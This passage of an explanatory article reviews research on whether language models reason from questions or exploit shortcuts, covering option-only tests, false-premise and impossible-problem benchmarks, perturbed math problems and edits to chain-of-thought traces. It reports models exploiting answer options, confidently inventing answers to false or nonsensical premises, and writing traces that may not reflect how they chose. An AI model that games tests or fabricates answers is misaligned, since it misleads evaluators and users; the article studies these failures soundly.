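| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% |

GPT-5 reached 55.7% on the science questions from the options alone. For a model that can do this, a right answer raises the odds that it used the question by a factor of at most 1 / 0.557 ≈ 1.8, compared with 4 for a model that would otherwise guess blindly. Reasoning improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was missing, compared with at least 25 when the models had the question.

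Balepur and colleagues argue that answering correctly without the question is not always a flaw. They read 180 of the traces that three models wrote without the question and sorted the strategies they found. Some were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Others used knowledge that the test was meant to measure, for example to rule out false statements or work out the missing question. When the models guessed a missing science question, their guess matched the real one 83% of the time if their answer was right and 9% of the time if it was wrong. The researchers compare this to a student with partial knowledge who guesses intelligently.

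The gap between 83% and 9% is less informative than it looks. A model that picks the right option, even by a shallow method, has a good chance of naming a question that this option answers. A model that picks a wrong option will tend to name a question that suits that option, which is unlikely to be the real question. The traces also may not describe how the model chose. The researchers checked the traces in three ways, including planting duplicated or absurd options to see whether the traces would mention them. They treat the traces only as "soft evidence".

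They are right that a model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has it, just as someone who could guess an answer may prefer to work it out. The test is therefore more informative when accuracy drops to chance without the question, because the right answers with the question must then have depended on it. If accuracy stays high, the test doesn't show whether the model used the question when it had it.

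### What audits of published tests have found

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) built *BenchMarker*, a tool that audits multiple-choice tests, and ran it on 12 well-known tests. To separate shortcuts from intelligent guesses, it records a shortcut only if three strong models, by majority vote, find the right option without the question and guess a question that doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, this rule reduced the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%. The share was 31% on HellaSwag, about 23% on SocialIQA (questions about social situations) and 12% on MMLU.

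The shortcuts made little difference to scores. Ten models averaged 77% on the questions with shortcuts and 77% on the rest, and dropping the suspect questions didn't change the models' ranking. Bad question writing mattered more, as the models averaged 75% on questions that broke two or more rules of good test writing and 83% on the others. One attempt to make MMLU harder added wrong options written by a language model, but some weren't wrong. On a question whose answer was "zero" change, one of the added options was "does not change", which is also correct.

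The tool's verdicts on shortcuts agreed with human judgment only 82% of the time. It also has the same weakness as the 83% figure, since a model could find the right option first and then generate a matching question. This matters on TruthfulQA, where the right option is often a true statement among popular errors, so a model that can identify the true statement hardly needs the question.

Ovcharov treats that ability as a problem, using a bank of 11,990 four-option questions with which Ukraine examines candidates for appellate judgeships. One question asks which acts a person under 14 may perform independently. The right option is "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "various everyday transactions", a phrase the law doesn't use. Someone who knows the civil code could choose between them without seeing the question.

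Ovcharov tried to repair the bank by removing every question that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. That left 8,128 questions, on which Haiku scored 20.4% without the question, below chance. But GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% on them and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%, so filtering with one model did not stop stronger models from often answering correctly without the question.

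A model can also get a raw score above 25% by favoring one letter. Llama 3.1 8B chose A on 92% of the questions, and A was right on 29% of them, so that habit alone would earn it about 0.92 × 0.29 ≈ 27%, plus 2% from its other choices. It scored 29.2%, so it gained almost nothing from the content of the options. GPT-5.6 chose the four letters about equally often, which alone would earn it 25%, so the other 26.5 points came from the content of the options. Ovcharov found no sign that GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on questions they might have memorized, though this doesn't rule out memorization.

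The same method gave a very different result on LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams. Its options refer only to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii", so the answer can't be inferred from them when the question is missing. GPT-5.6 scored 22.8% without the question and 80.8% with it, so a right answer on LEXam has a likelihood ratio of 80.8 / 22.8 ≈ 3.5 in favor of the model having used the question. On the filtered Ukrainian exam, it scored 51.5% without the question and 95.8% with it, a ratio of 95.8 / 51.5 ≈ 1.9. A right answer on LEXam is therefore stronger evidence, even though the model's score there is lower.

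Ovcharov disagrees with Balepur's group mostly about what a test is for. An examiner who wants to know whether a model knows the law can accept an answer that came from recognizing real law. But that answer isn't enough for someone who wants to know whether the model worked from the question, because the model would have given the same answer to many other questions.

Researchers can also withhold the options and keep the question. In *From Small to Large* (2026), 12 models answered 2,576 medical questions in both forms, and accuracy fell by 31.3 percentage points when they had to write their own answer. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compared 27 models in the same way on 15 benchmarks and found that reasoning models are especially good at using the options. Some of the help that options give is legitimate. Substituting each option into an equation is a way of working from the question,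 and a question that has one best answer among four may have several acceptable answers when no options are listed. The drop in accuracy includes these effects, so it doesn't measure how much of the original score came from shortcuts.

### Questions with no good answer

Another kind of test keeps the question but removes information needed to answer it. Suppose the pencil problem becomes "A school buys 14 boxes of pencils, and teachers hand out 30 pencils. How many are left?" A model that produces the usual kind of answer might still write 138, while a model that works from the facts should point out that the number of pencils per box is missing. This change should stop the model from giving an answer, whereas an irrelevant detail added to a valid question should leave the answer unchanged.

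The simplest version is a multiple-choice question where every option is wrong. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues tried this with arithmetic, specialist knowledge and medical decisions in *Wait, that's not an option*. Models trained to be helpful after pretraining often picked a wrong option. Models that had only been pretrained refused more often, and their refusal rate rose with size. If training can make a model worse at refusing, a model that picks a wrong option may still be able to tell that all the options are wrong.

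*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) compares how models respond to a missing fact and to an invented one. In one example, a model had to find the total earned from selling 14 items without knowing the price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that it couldn't determine the total. When it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model answered $42 without comment. That answer is defensible, because a user who writes "given that" may be supplying the price. Some replies to questions about a written passage are harder to defend, because the models claimed that the passage itself contained the invented figure.

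False premises in ordinary questions are harder to detect. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which assume something untrue. The models answered the false-premise questions as fluently as the sound ones. Asking them directly whether a question was sound helped little. Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound questions an average score of 0.93 and the false-premise ones 0.84.

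A model that refuses everything would pass any test made only of flawed questions, so the best studies also include ordinary ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on users' own devices. It declined or corrected only 30.9% of 110 questions with false premises and invented answers to the rest. It refused 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions, so it was not cautious in general. Comparable small models did much better.

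Larger models also often miss false premises. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked 21 models about more than 60,000 terms and entities that don't exist, and none of the models reliably declined. The models often recognized that a term was fictitious when asked directly, but not when asked for its properties. The largest model in each family and the reasoning models invented answers more often than smaller and general-purpose ones. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) tests false premises about quantum computing, such as the claim that Shor's algorithm, which factors integers, solves all NP-complete problems. Claude Opus 4.5 handled 65.7% of 350 such questions correctly, GPT-5.2 Pro 64.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 61.1%. They scored 79.7%, 81.4% and 75.4% on ordinary open-ended questions on the subject, so they knew more than their handling of false premises suggests.

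The most extreme test, Peter Gostev's BullshitBench, has 100 questions that combine real technical terms in ways that make no sense. Arena, which runs public rankings of language models, published results for more than 80 models and settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected the nonsense 91% of the time, GPT-5.4 48% of the time, and some models only 2%. Letting models reason for longer didn't reliably help and often made results worse. Arena suggests that training on solvable problems teaches models to try to solve whatever they receive.

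These figures probably reflect more than the ability to detect nonsense. Three language models grade the replies, and only a clear refusal to engage gets full marks. A model that notices the problem, mentions it and then tries to help scores lower than one that simply declines. *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique of the test, argues that this rewards a style of response as well as the detection of nonsense. One of the graders, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also the model at the top of the ranking.

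Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, measured detection and refusal separately. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a solvable version and a version made impossible by changing one value or assumption. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push but not pull, and the other data imply that the beam's left end lifts by 3.49 mm. The solvable version includes a gauge reading that agrees with this, while the reading in the impossible version has the end moving down by 2.84 mm. The model has to mark each problem as "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt doesn't warn that some problems are faulty.

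Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. GPT-5.5 rejected 28, Opus 5 rejected 23, Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Skill at solving problems didn't fully explain the differences, since GPT-5.5 solved fewer problems than Opus 4.8 on a separate set of 25 solvable ones (16 versus 19).

The paired versions make these rejections strong evidence of reasoning. Both versions of the beam problem look equally ordinary, and a reading of 2.84 mm looks wrong only if one works out what the beam should do. Thirteen of the 14 models rarely rejected a solvable problem, and 275 of their 279 rejections named the planted flaw. The other model, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 10 impossible problems and 14 solvable ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand, so its rejections are no evidence that it had found a flaw.

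A failure to reject was much weaker evidence against reasoning. Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 impossible problems between them. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and in 11 of them the model answered a corrected version of the problem and marked the original as "solved". In the beam case, Fable 5.1 pointed out that the gauge reading contradicted the rest of the data and gave the correct solution without it. A reader who saw only the status would have thought the model had missed the flaw.

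Yang and Wang then retested four models with the label "flawed" instead of "cannot solve", and asked them to name and explain any defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones. How often a model rejects bad questions therefore depends partly on the replies the test allows. A rejection rate also means little without the model's accuracy on matching good questions.

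## Tests that change the question

Withholding the question only tests whether a model can answer without it. To study how the model uses a question it can see, researchers make a controlled edit to the question, called a *perturbation*, and compare the model's answers before and after.

### Two kinds of edit

Some edits to the question, such as new names, a rewording or an irrelevant detail, should not change the answer. Adding to the pencil problem that five of the pencils are shorter than the rest still leaves 138 pencils. Other edits, such as a new number or condition, should change the answer in a known way. With 15 boxes instead of 14, 150 pencils are left.

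A model has to pass both kinds of test because there is an easy way to pass either one alone:

| | Still answers 138 when five pencils are shorter | Changes its answer when five pencils are shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 150 for 15 boxes | Behaves as a model that works from the question should | Reacts to any new detail, for example by subtracting 5 |
| Still answers 138 for 15 boxes | Repeats a stored answer | Varies for some other reason, such as chance or wording |

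The two error terms in Højer's formal definition of invariance express the same pair of requirements. Averages can hide a model's failure to meet them. A model that always repeats its old answer scores 100% on the edits that shouldn't matter and 0% on those that should. A model that changes its answer after every edit gets the opposite scores, so both average 50%. Even a model that scores 90% on each kind of edit might pass both kinds on only 80% of the questions. It is therefore better to score the edits to each question together, although most of the studies below report separate averages.

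Edits that should change the answer also vary in how much they test. A model that relies on a stored template, like the one for pencil problems, answers correctly when an edit changes only the numbers but not when the edit changes the steps.

### School problems with new numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Apple, is the best-known test of this kind. It turns 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. It fills each template 50 times to make 5,000 new questions that need the same steps as the originals. The paper also includes longer versions of the questions. In one problem, a phone call costs one rate for the first 10 minutes and a lower rate afterward. The longer versions add a third rate after 25 minutes, and then a discount on large bills. A separate set, GSM-NoOp,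 adds a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

They tested 25 models, each of which saw eight worked examples before every question. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
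| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers in a question lowered accuracy more than changing the names, and adding irrelevant details lowered it most. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another, Liam is buying school supplies that now cost $291 and were 10% cheaper last year. The task is to find what he should pay now, but o1-preview took off the 10% and answered $261.90.

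Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models couldn't reason logically and were instead imitating steps from their training data. The article drew a lot of attention, and people still cite it as evidence about language models in general.

### Were the drops real?

The drop on new numbers is much less well established than the drop on irrelevant details. Desi Ivanova and two co-authors point out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that 100 questions give only a rough estimate of a model's ability. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of the original questions right, which is compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 93%, and its 82.1% on the new questions falls inside that range. They found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions, and one did significantly better.

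Mirzadeh and colleagues found statistically significant drops for most models, but their test treated the score on the original 100 questions as exact. In a later appendix, they concede that their results aren't significant under the critics' assumptions, though they still prefer their own assumptions.

They had also noticed that scores varied more from one set of 100 questions to another as the problems got longer, and took this as a sign that the models were finding it harder to match patterns. The ICLR Blogposts analysis gives a simpler reason. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *p*, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation, in percentage points, of

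√(100 × *p* × (1 − *p*))

The predicted variation is largest when *p* is one half. For Phi-3.5-mini, the formula predicts 3.8 points on the new questions, 4.8 with one extra clause and 5.0 with two. The reported figures were 3.4, 5.4 and 6.3, so most of the variation would appear however the model produced its answers.

The new questions also contain larger numbers. In a template about a child's toys, the total is between 100 and 500, while the original question has 62 toys. Ivanova and her co-authors estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers more like the original ones. That 4.5-point gap is about three-quarters the size of the model's overall loss of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single template.

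Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, went further by running 20 of the open models again, which gave them a result for every question. They modeled the chance of a right answer as

log-odds(correct) = *a*ₜ + *b* × *new*

where *a*ₜ is the difficulty of template *t* and *new* is 1 for an edited question and 0 for an original. If *b* is clearly different from zero, the edits made a difference beyond the difficulty of the template. It was for 8 of the 20 models. They then added a term for the size of the numbers in each question, the sum of their base-10 logarithms. The pencil problem's 14, 12 and 30 give about 3.7, and 140, 120 and 300 would give 6.7. With this term in the model, the effect of the edits was no longer significant for four of the eight.

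They also varied the format of the worked examples to see what was causing the remaining drops. Phi-2 did worse on the edited questions when it wrote its working in words, but not when it wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to the computer, which suggests that its steps were right but its arithmetic was wrong. Gemma-2b's score on the edited questions improved relative to its score on the originals when the format made it list the given quantities first, so it may have been matching numbers to the wrong quantities. Reliance on patterns from training was the best explanation they found for only two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral.

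With only 100 original questions, a real drop of five points could easily fail to reach statistical significance, and the ICLR Blogposts analysis found weak evidence of a decline across the models as a group. But even the reported drops don't support a general claim that the models weren't reasoning. Gemma2-9b-it still answered 79% of the new questions correctly, and a model that only repeated published answers would have got almost none of them right. At most, the drops suggest that these models had memorized some of the original answers. The results don't rule out the use of stored templates, which would still give correct answers to most of the edited questions.

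### Details that might matter

The statistical objections don't apply to GSM-NoOp, which adds irrelevant details to the questions. The ICLR Blogposts analysis found that all 25 models did significantly worse on it, and describes these as the most interesting results for the debate. The objection to GSM-NoOp is about the questions themselves.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a retest from March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released the GSM-NoOp questions, so Opus 4.6 followed the published examples and wrote an irrelevant detail for each of 1,000 questions. On the 945 usable results, the models' accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study.

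Another model, GPT-5.5, then checked whether each detail was irrelevant and approved only 117 of the 945. One rejected detail, "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", leaves the question with two prices. An approved detail mentions a bulk discount for buying at least 50 anchors, when the customer buys fewer. On the 117 approved questions, the models scored 0 to 2 percentage points lower than on the versions without the detail, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

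According to the retest, the original drop came from the ambiguous details, because a model can reasonably assume that a questioner mentions something because it matters. This is Grice's maxim of relation again. It explains many of the questions well, but not all of them. The kiwi and Liam answers were mistakes, since small kiwis are still kiwis and a bill that Liam pays now doesn't depend on last year's prices.

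The filter may also have made the test too easy. Good details for testing relevance look as if they might matter until careful reading shows that they don't, and a cautious checker could throw out exactly those. The checkers also didn't agree well, with Opus keeping about 36% of the questions and GPT-5.5 keeping 12%, although the drop was small under both. The sample of 117 questions is too small to rule out a loss of a few points, but it is large enough to rule out a loss of 30.

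The retest is often more informative about the 2024 test than about progress since then. It included GPT-4o, which was also in the original study, in the version that was current when that study came out. GPT-4o too had no clear drop on the approved questions, so a good part of its 32-point loss in 2024 probably came from how the questions were written rather than from an inability to tell what matters. Newer models also do well on the approved questions, but these are grade-school problems, so success on them is a low bar.

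### When the old method no longer works

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, built from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high school competitions. PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two slightly edited versions of each problem, and other annotators checked the answers. The simple edit changes the answer but not the method, while the hard edit makes the original method fail.

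| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The results for MetaMath-13B, a small model specialized in math, show what memorization looks like in this kind of test. Some of the 279 problems come from MATH's training set and the rest from its test set. On the training problems, MetaMath got 32.3% of the originals right but only 7.3% of the simple edits. On the test problems, it got 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the simple edits right, so its advantage on the training problems disappeared when the numbers changed. The reasoning models o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had no comparable drop on the simple edits.

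All 18 models in the study did worse on the hard edits, but those problems are harder, so any solver would do somewhat worse on them. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 wrong solutions each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, choosing problems where the model could solve an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorized methods. These figures are rough because the samples are small. For o1-mini, 8 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 61%.

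In one problem, ten people sit around a table, and three of them are chosen at random to give a presentation. The original question asks for the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The hard edit gives the presenters an order and asks for the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now sit in the middle, so the answer is a third as large, 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly wrote that the three must sit consecutively, but then gave the old answer of 1/12. In 20 further attempts, it got the problem right half the time, and only 30% of its mistakes were of this kind, so a single wrong answer would have been a poor guide to what the model could do.

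Showing models the original problem and its solution helped nearly all of them with the simple edits. On the hard edits, it helped the large commercial models solve many problems they had previously failed, but it also led them to fail almost as many that they had previously solved, so most models gained less than five points overall. A model that had checked whether the original method still applied would have been misled less often.

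*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) cites work of this kind to support its claim that many studies have shown that language models have no true mathematical understanding and solve problems by complex pattern matching. The MATH-Perturb results don't support so broad a claim. o1-mini solved 78% of problems that experts had designed to defeat the familiar method, so it must do more than apply familiar methods whether or not they fit.

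Another kind of test keeps the question but changes an assumption behind it, so that a practiced method fails. For example, 14 + 17 is 31 in ordinary arithmetic but 32 in base 9, where a column carries over at nine instead of ten. Someone who understands addition can work this out, but someone who has only memorized sums will answer 31. *Reasoning or Reciting* (2023) used 11 such pairs of tasks, including arithmetic, to test GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) formally describes a task as a function *f* that maps an input *x* and a set of background assumptions *w* to an output *y*. The test changes *w* and keeps *f* and *x* the same.

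The models did substantially worse under the unfamiliar assumptions, though usually better than chance. To check that the models understood each new assumption, the researchers also asked a simple question about it. For base 9, they might ask which number comes after 28 (the answer is 30). GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did worse on the tasks, so misunderstanding the instructions doesn't explain its drop. The researchers concluded that the models had some general ability but relied on procedures narrowly tied to the usual conditions.

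That is a reasonable conclusion about these models, but most people would also do worse in base 9, and they wouldn't take that as a sign that they can't add. Anyone who learns from examples does sums more reliably in the base they have practiced. The gap between the base-10 and base-9 scores therefore measures how much a model depends on practice. The base-9 score is better evidence of whether it can reason, since memorized base-10 sums give the wrong answer whenever the two bases disagree.

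Editing the questions can also help interpret other tests. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied three open models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. In languages such as English, French and Chinese, the largest model correctly answered about a fifth of 250 grade-school problems before writing any trace. It might have calculated the answers silently, or it might have remembered them, since the problems come from GSM8K. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers changed the numbers in the problems and paraphrased them. They found that the models had partly memorized the problems but could still reach answers early in languages with plenty of training text, and that the larger models were better at this.

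### Bigger versions of the same puzzle

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with GSM-Symbolic, used puzzles whose size could be increased without changing the rules, and a program checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. The other puzzles were Checker Jumping, where red and blue checkers swap sides, River Crossing, where pairs of people cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be together, and Blocks World, where the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

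The main comparison paired models that write long reasoning traces with closely related models that don't: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. On the smallest puzzles, the models without long traces did as well or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write shorter traces, although they had room for longer ones.

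*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the models had a limit on how much they could write, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is. According to its acknowledgments, Claude Opus wrote most of the paper.

The objection about length is right for the largest towers but not for the ones where the models began to fail. The prompt asked for a full list of moves both in the trace and in the answer, and the limit was 64,000 tokens. If each move takes about ten tokens to write, two lists would need about 164,000 tokens for 13 disks and 82,000 for 12. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the towers with more than 12 disks, though by this estimate they should have dropped 12 as well. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and two lists for eight disks would need only about 5,100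 tokens. The first wrong move for eight disks also came after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before the model could run out of tokens.

The objection about impossible puzzles is correct. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs if the boat holds three, so a model's failure to solve those cases was not an error. The revised version leaves out those cases, which it describes as a change in the puzzle's structure, and notes that most models had already failed with three pairs.

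Occasional slips could explain much of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will finish 31 moves 73% of the time, 127 moves 28% of the time, 255 moves 8% of the time and 1,023 moves almost never. Its accuracy would fall to nearly zero as the tower grew, even though it used the same method throughout. Giving the models the algorithm in the prompt didn't help, which fits this explanation, since a model that already knows the method gains nothing from being told it. R1 still collapsed at eight disks when it always picked its most probable token, but a model can make slips without random sampling.

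The same slip rate can't explain the other puzzles. Three pairs can cross the river in 11 trips, which a model that gets 99% of its moves right would manage about 90% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong after about four. Accuracy on Checker Jumping collapsed at four checkers of each color, which takes 24 moves. A model would have to get about 15% of its moves wrong to fail nearly every time at that length. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles with more pairs are rare on the web, so the models may not have seen many of them. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the models relied on familiar examples. But River Crossing may also be harder than its length suggests, because the player has to search for moves that keep everyone safe.

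Researchers also disagree about the role of tools. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, accept the measurements but blame the collapse on the experimental setup. They call it an "agentic gap", a limit on what models can carry out rather than on how they reason. Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model that wrote one might only be recalling it. They are right, and a model that recalled the Tower of Hanoi program would solve the puzzle perfectly for any number of disks. But the objection also applies to their own test, because a model could know the method from its training data and still lose its place in a list of 255 moves.

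In 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "Modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue". He gave no scores, and added that it would be interesting to revisit the results. Subbarao Kambhampati agrees that newer models can handle a wider range of problems, though the gains are uneven, but he thinks they have mostly absorbed more examples rather than learned the underlying algorithms. Running the same puzzles on current models would test Bubeck's claim. Settling his disagreement with Kambhampati would also require puzzles with new rules, since the originals have been public since 2025. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory got results similar to Apple's, says users want a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

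### Why a model might fail an edited question

A failure can come from a shortcut, but these studies contain several other causes, and each one calls for a different check.

| Cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut | Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives the old answer of 1/12 for the presenters | See whether the wrong answer is the one that the old question or method would give |
| A slip in carrying out the steps | Phi-2 gets larger sums wrong | Provide a calculator, or see whether errors increase with the number of steps |
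| A flawed edit | Six pairs can't cross the river in a boat for three | Prove that a solution exists before testing |
| A reasonable reading of an odd question | A model uses last month's price when the question gives two | Ask the model how it read the question, then clarify it and try again |
| Trouble with the format | Llama-3-8B leaves many answers blank when the worked examples change style | Ask for the answer in a plainer form |

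For most models in MATH-Perturb, fewer than 10% of the errors on the hard edits matched the answer to the original problem, which is less support for memorization than one might expect. The exceptions were o1-mini and two Gemini models. The true share of errors caused by shortcuts may be higher, because a model can misapply the original problem's method and get a new wrong answer.

Flawed edits weaken the evidence from every failure, because nobody can tell in advance which failures they will cause. In the first section's example, a model that reasons failed the edited question 15% of the time and one that used a shortcut failed it 95% of the time, so one failure lowered the probability that a model was reasoning from 50% to 14%. Suppose that 30% of the edited questions are so badly written that both models always fail them. The reasoning model then fails 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.15 ≈ 40% of the time,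 and the other fails 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 97% of the time. One failure now lowers the probability from 50% to only about 30%.

People can help find such edits. If careful readers also give the "wrong" answer, the question needs rewriting. Of the studies here, MATH-Perturb did the most checking. Independent annotators confirmed each answer, and the researchers rechecked every problem where o1-mini disagreed with them.

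### Passing a test that has leaked

An edited question stops being new once someone publishes it. The GSM-Symbolic questions and templates have been available online since 2024, so developers may have trained models on them, deliberately or not. Apple never released GSM-NoOp, so it may have leaked less, though its kiwi problem is well known.

Even a modest chance that the edited question and its answer leaked into the training data weakens the test. In the same example, a model that used a shortcut passed the edited question only 5% of the time. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a leak, and that with a leak this model could recall the answer and pass 85% of the time. Its overall chance of passing is then 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 21%. The likelihood ratio falls from 17 to about 4, and the probability of reasoning after one pass falls from 94% to 80%.

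Researchers can generate new numbers for each test, which prevents a model from recalling the answer but not from learning the template. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, made from templates that weren't in the test. It got slightly better at other problems with one extra clause and worse at those with two. This was one experiment on a small model, but it shows that improvement on one kind of edit doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

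A model that has learned a template that works for any numbers has learned something real, as a child does who can now solve every problem of that type. But the model may not notice when the template doesn't apply. A new change to the rules or conditions is therefore more informative than new numbers, especially when it looks as minor as a change that doesn't affect anything important. Yang and Wang tested models this way with pairs of engineering problems, and the strongest models of 2026 did well.

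Shojaee and colleagues also compared models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high school students. People scored higher on the 2025 edition, which suggests it was easier, but the models did worse on it. The researchers take this as a possible sign that the 2024 questions had leaked into the training data. The comparison works only while the newer exam stays out of the training data.

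## Tests that edit the written reasoning

Editing the question can show that a model's answer depends on the question's content, but not whether it also depends on the reasoning the model writes before answering. To test this, researchers edit the written reasoning and leave the question unchanged. This is an *intervention*, a deliberate change to one part of a process, with the rest held fixed, to see what depends on that part.

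Suppose a model's trace for the pencil problem reads "14 boxes of 12 is 168. Taking away 30 leaves 138." Researchers can cut the trace after the first sentence and make the model answer at once, which is called *forced answering*. They can also insert a mistake, such as "14 boxes of 12 is 158", and let the model continue, or reword the trace without changing its meaning. If the model uses the content of its trace, it should sometimes miss 138 when the trace is cut short and tend to answer 128 after the mistake, but the rewording should not affect its answer.

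### Cutting, spoiling and rewording

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed these tests and tried them on a chatbot with 175 billion parameters. They collected 100 traces, averaging about four sentences each, for every question in eight multiple-choice benchmarks. For forced answering, they cut each trace off after each sentence, had the model answer, and recorded how often that answer matched the one it gave after the full trace.

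In the mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence of the chatbot's trace to contain an error, and the chatbot continued from there. In one algebra question, 30% of a people called Huhulians own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% own at least four. After the other model changed 24% to 20%, the chatbot calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%.

Each score below is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut or spoiled the trace. A score of 0 means that no edit changed the answer.

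| Test | Cutting short | Inserting a mistake | Accuracy gained from writing a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (grade-school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

The model relied heavily on its trace for algebra and hardly at all for easy science, where it was right 96% of the time without one. On the logic questions, the trace often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy.

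Rewording the written reasoning left accuracy about the same. The model that did the rewording hadn't seen the question, so it couldn't add extra help. This is evidence against the idea that the chatbot encoded useful information in its choice of words.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On sums, larger models relied less on their traces, and all the models relied less on them when the sums were easier. The researchers describe the larger models' reasoning as less faithful. But if a model can do a sum without writing anything, it has little need for the written steps. The steps may still describe a correct way to do the sum, and the model may have calculated the answer silently, as DeepSeek V3 did when researchers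 gave it filler text instead of steps.

A low score therefore isn't evidence against relevance-driven reasoning. Forced answering can't distinguish silent calculation from recall, so when Liu and colleagues found models answering early, they also changed the numbers.

### Scoring one step at a time

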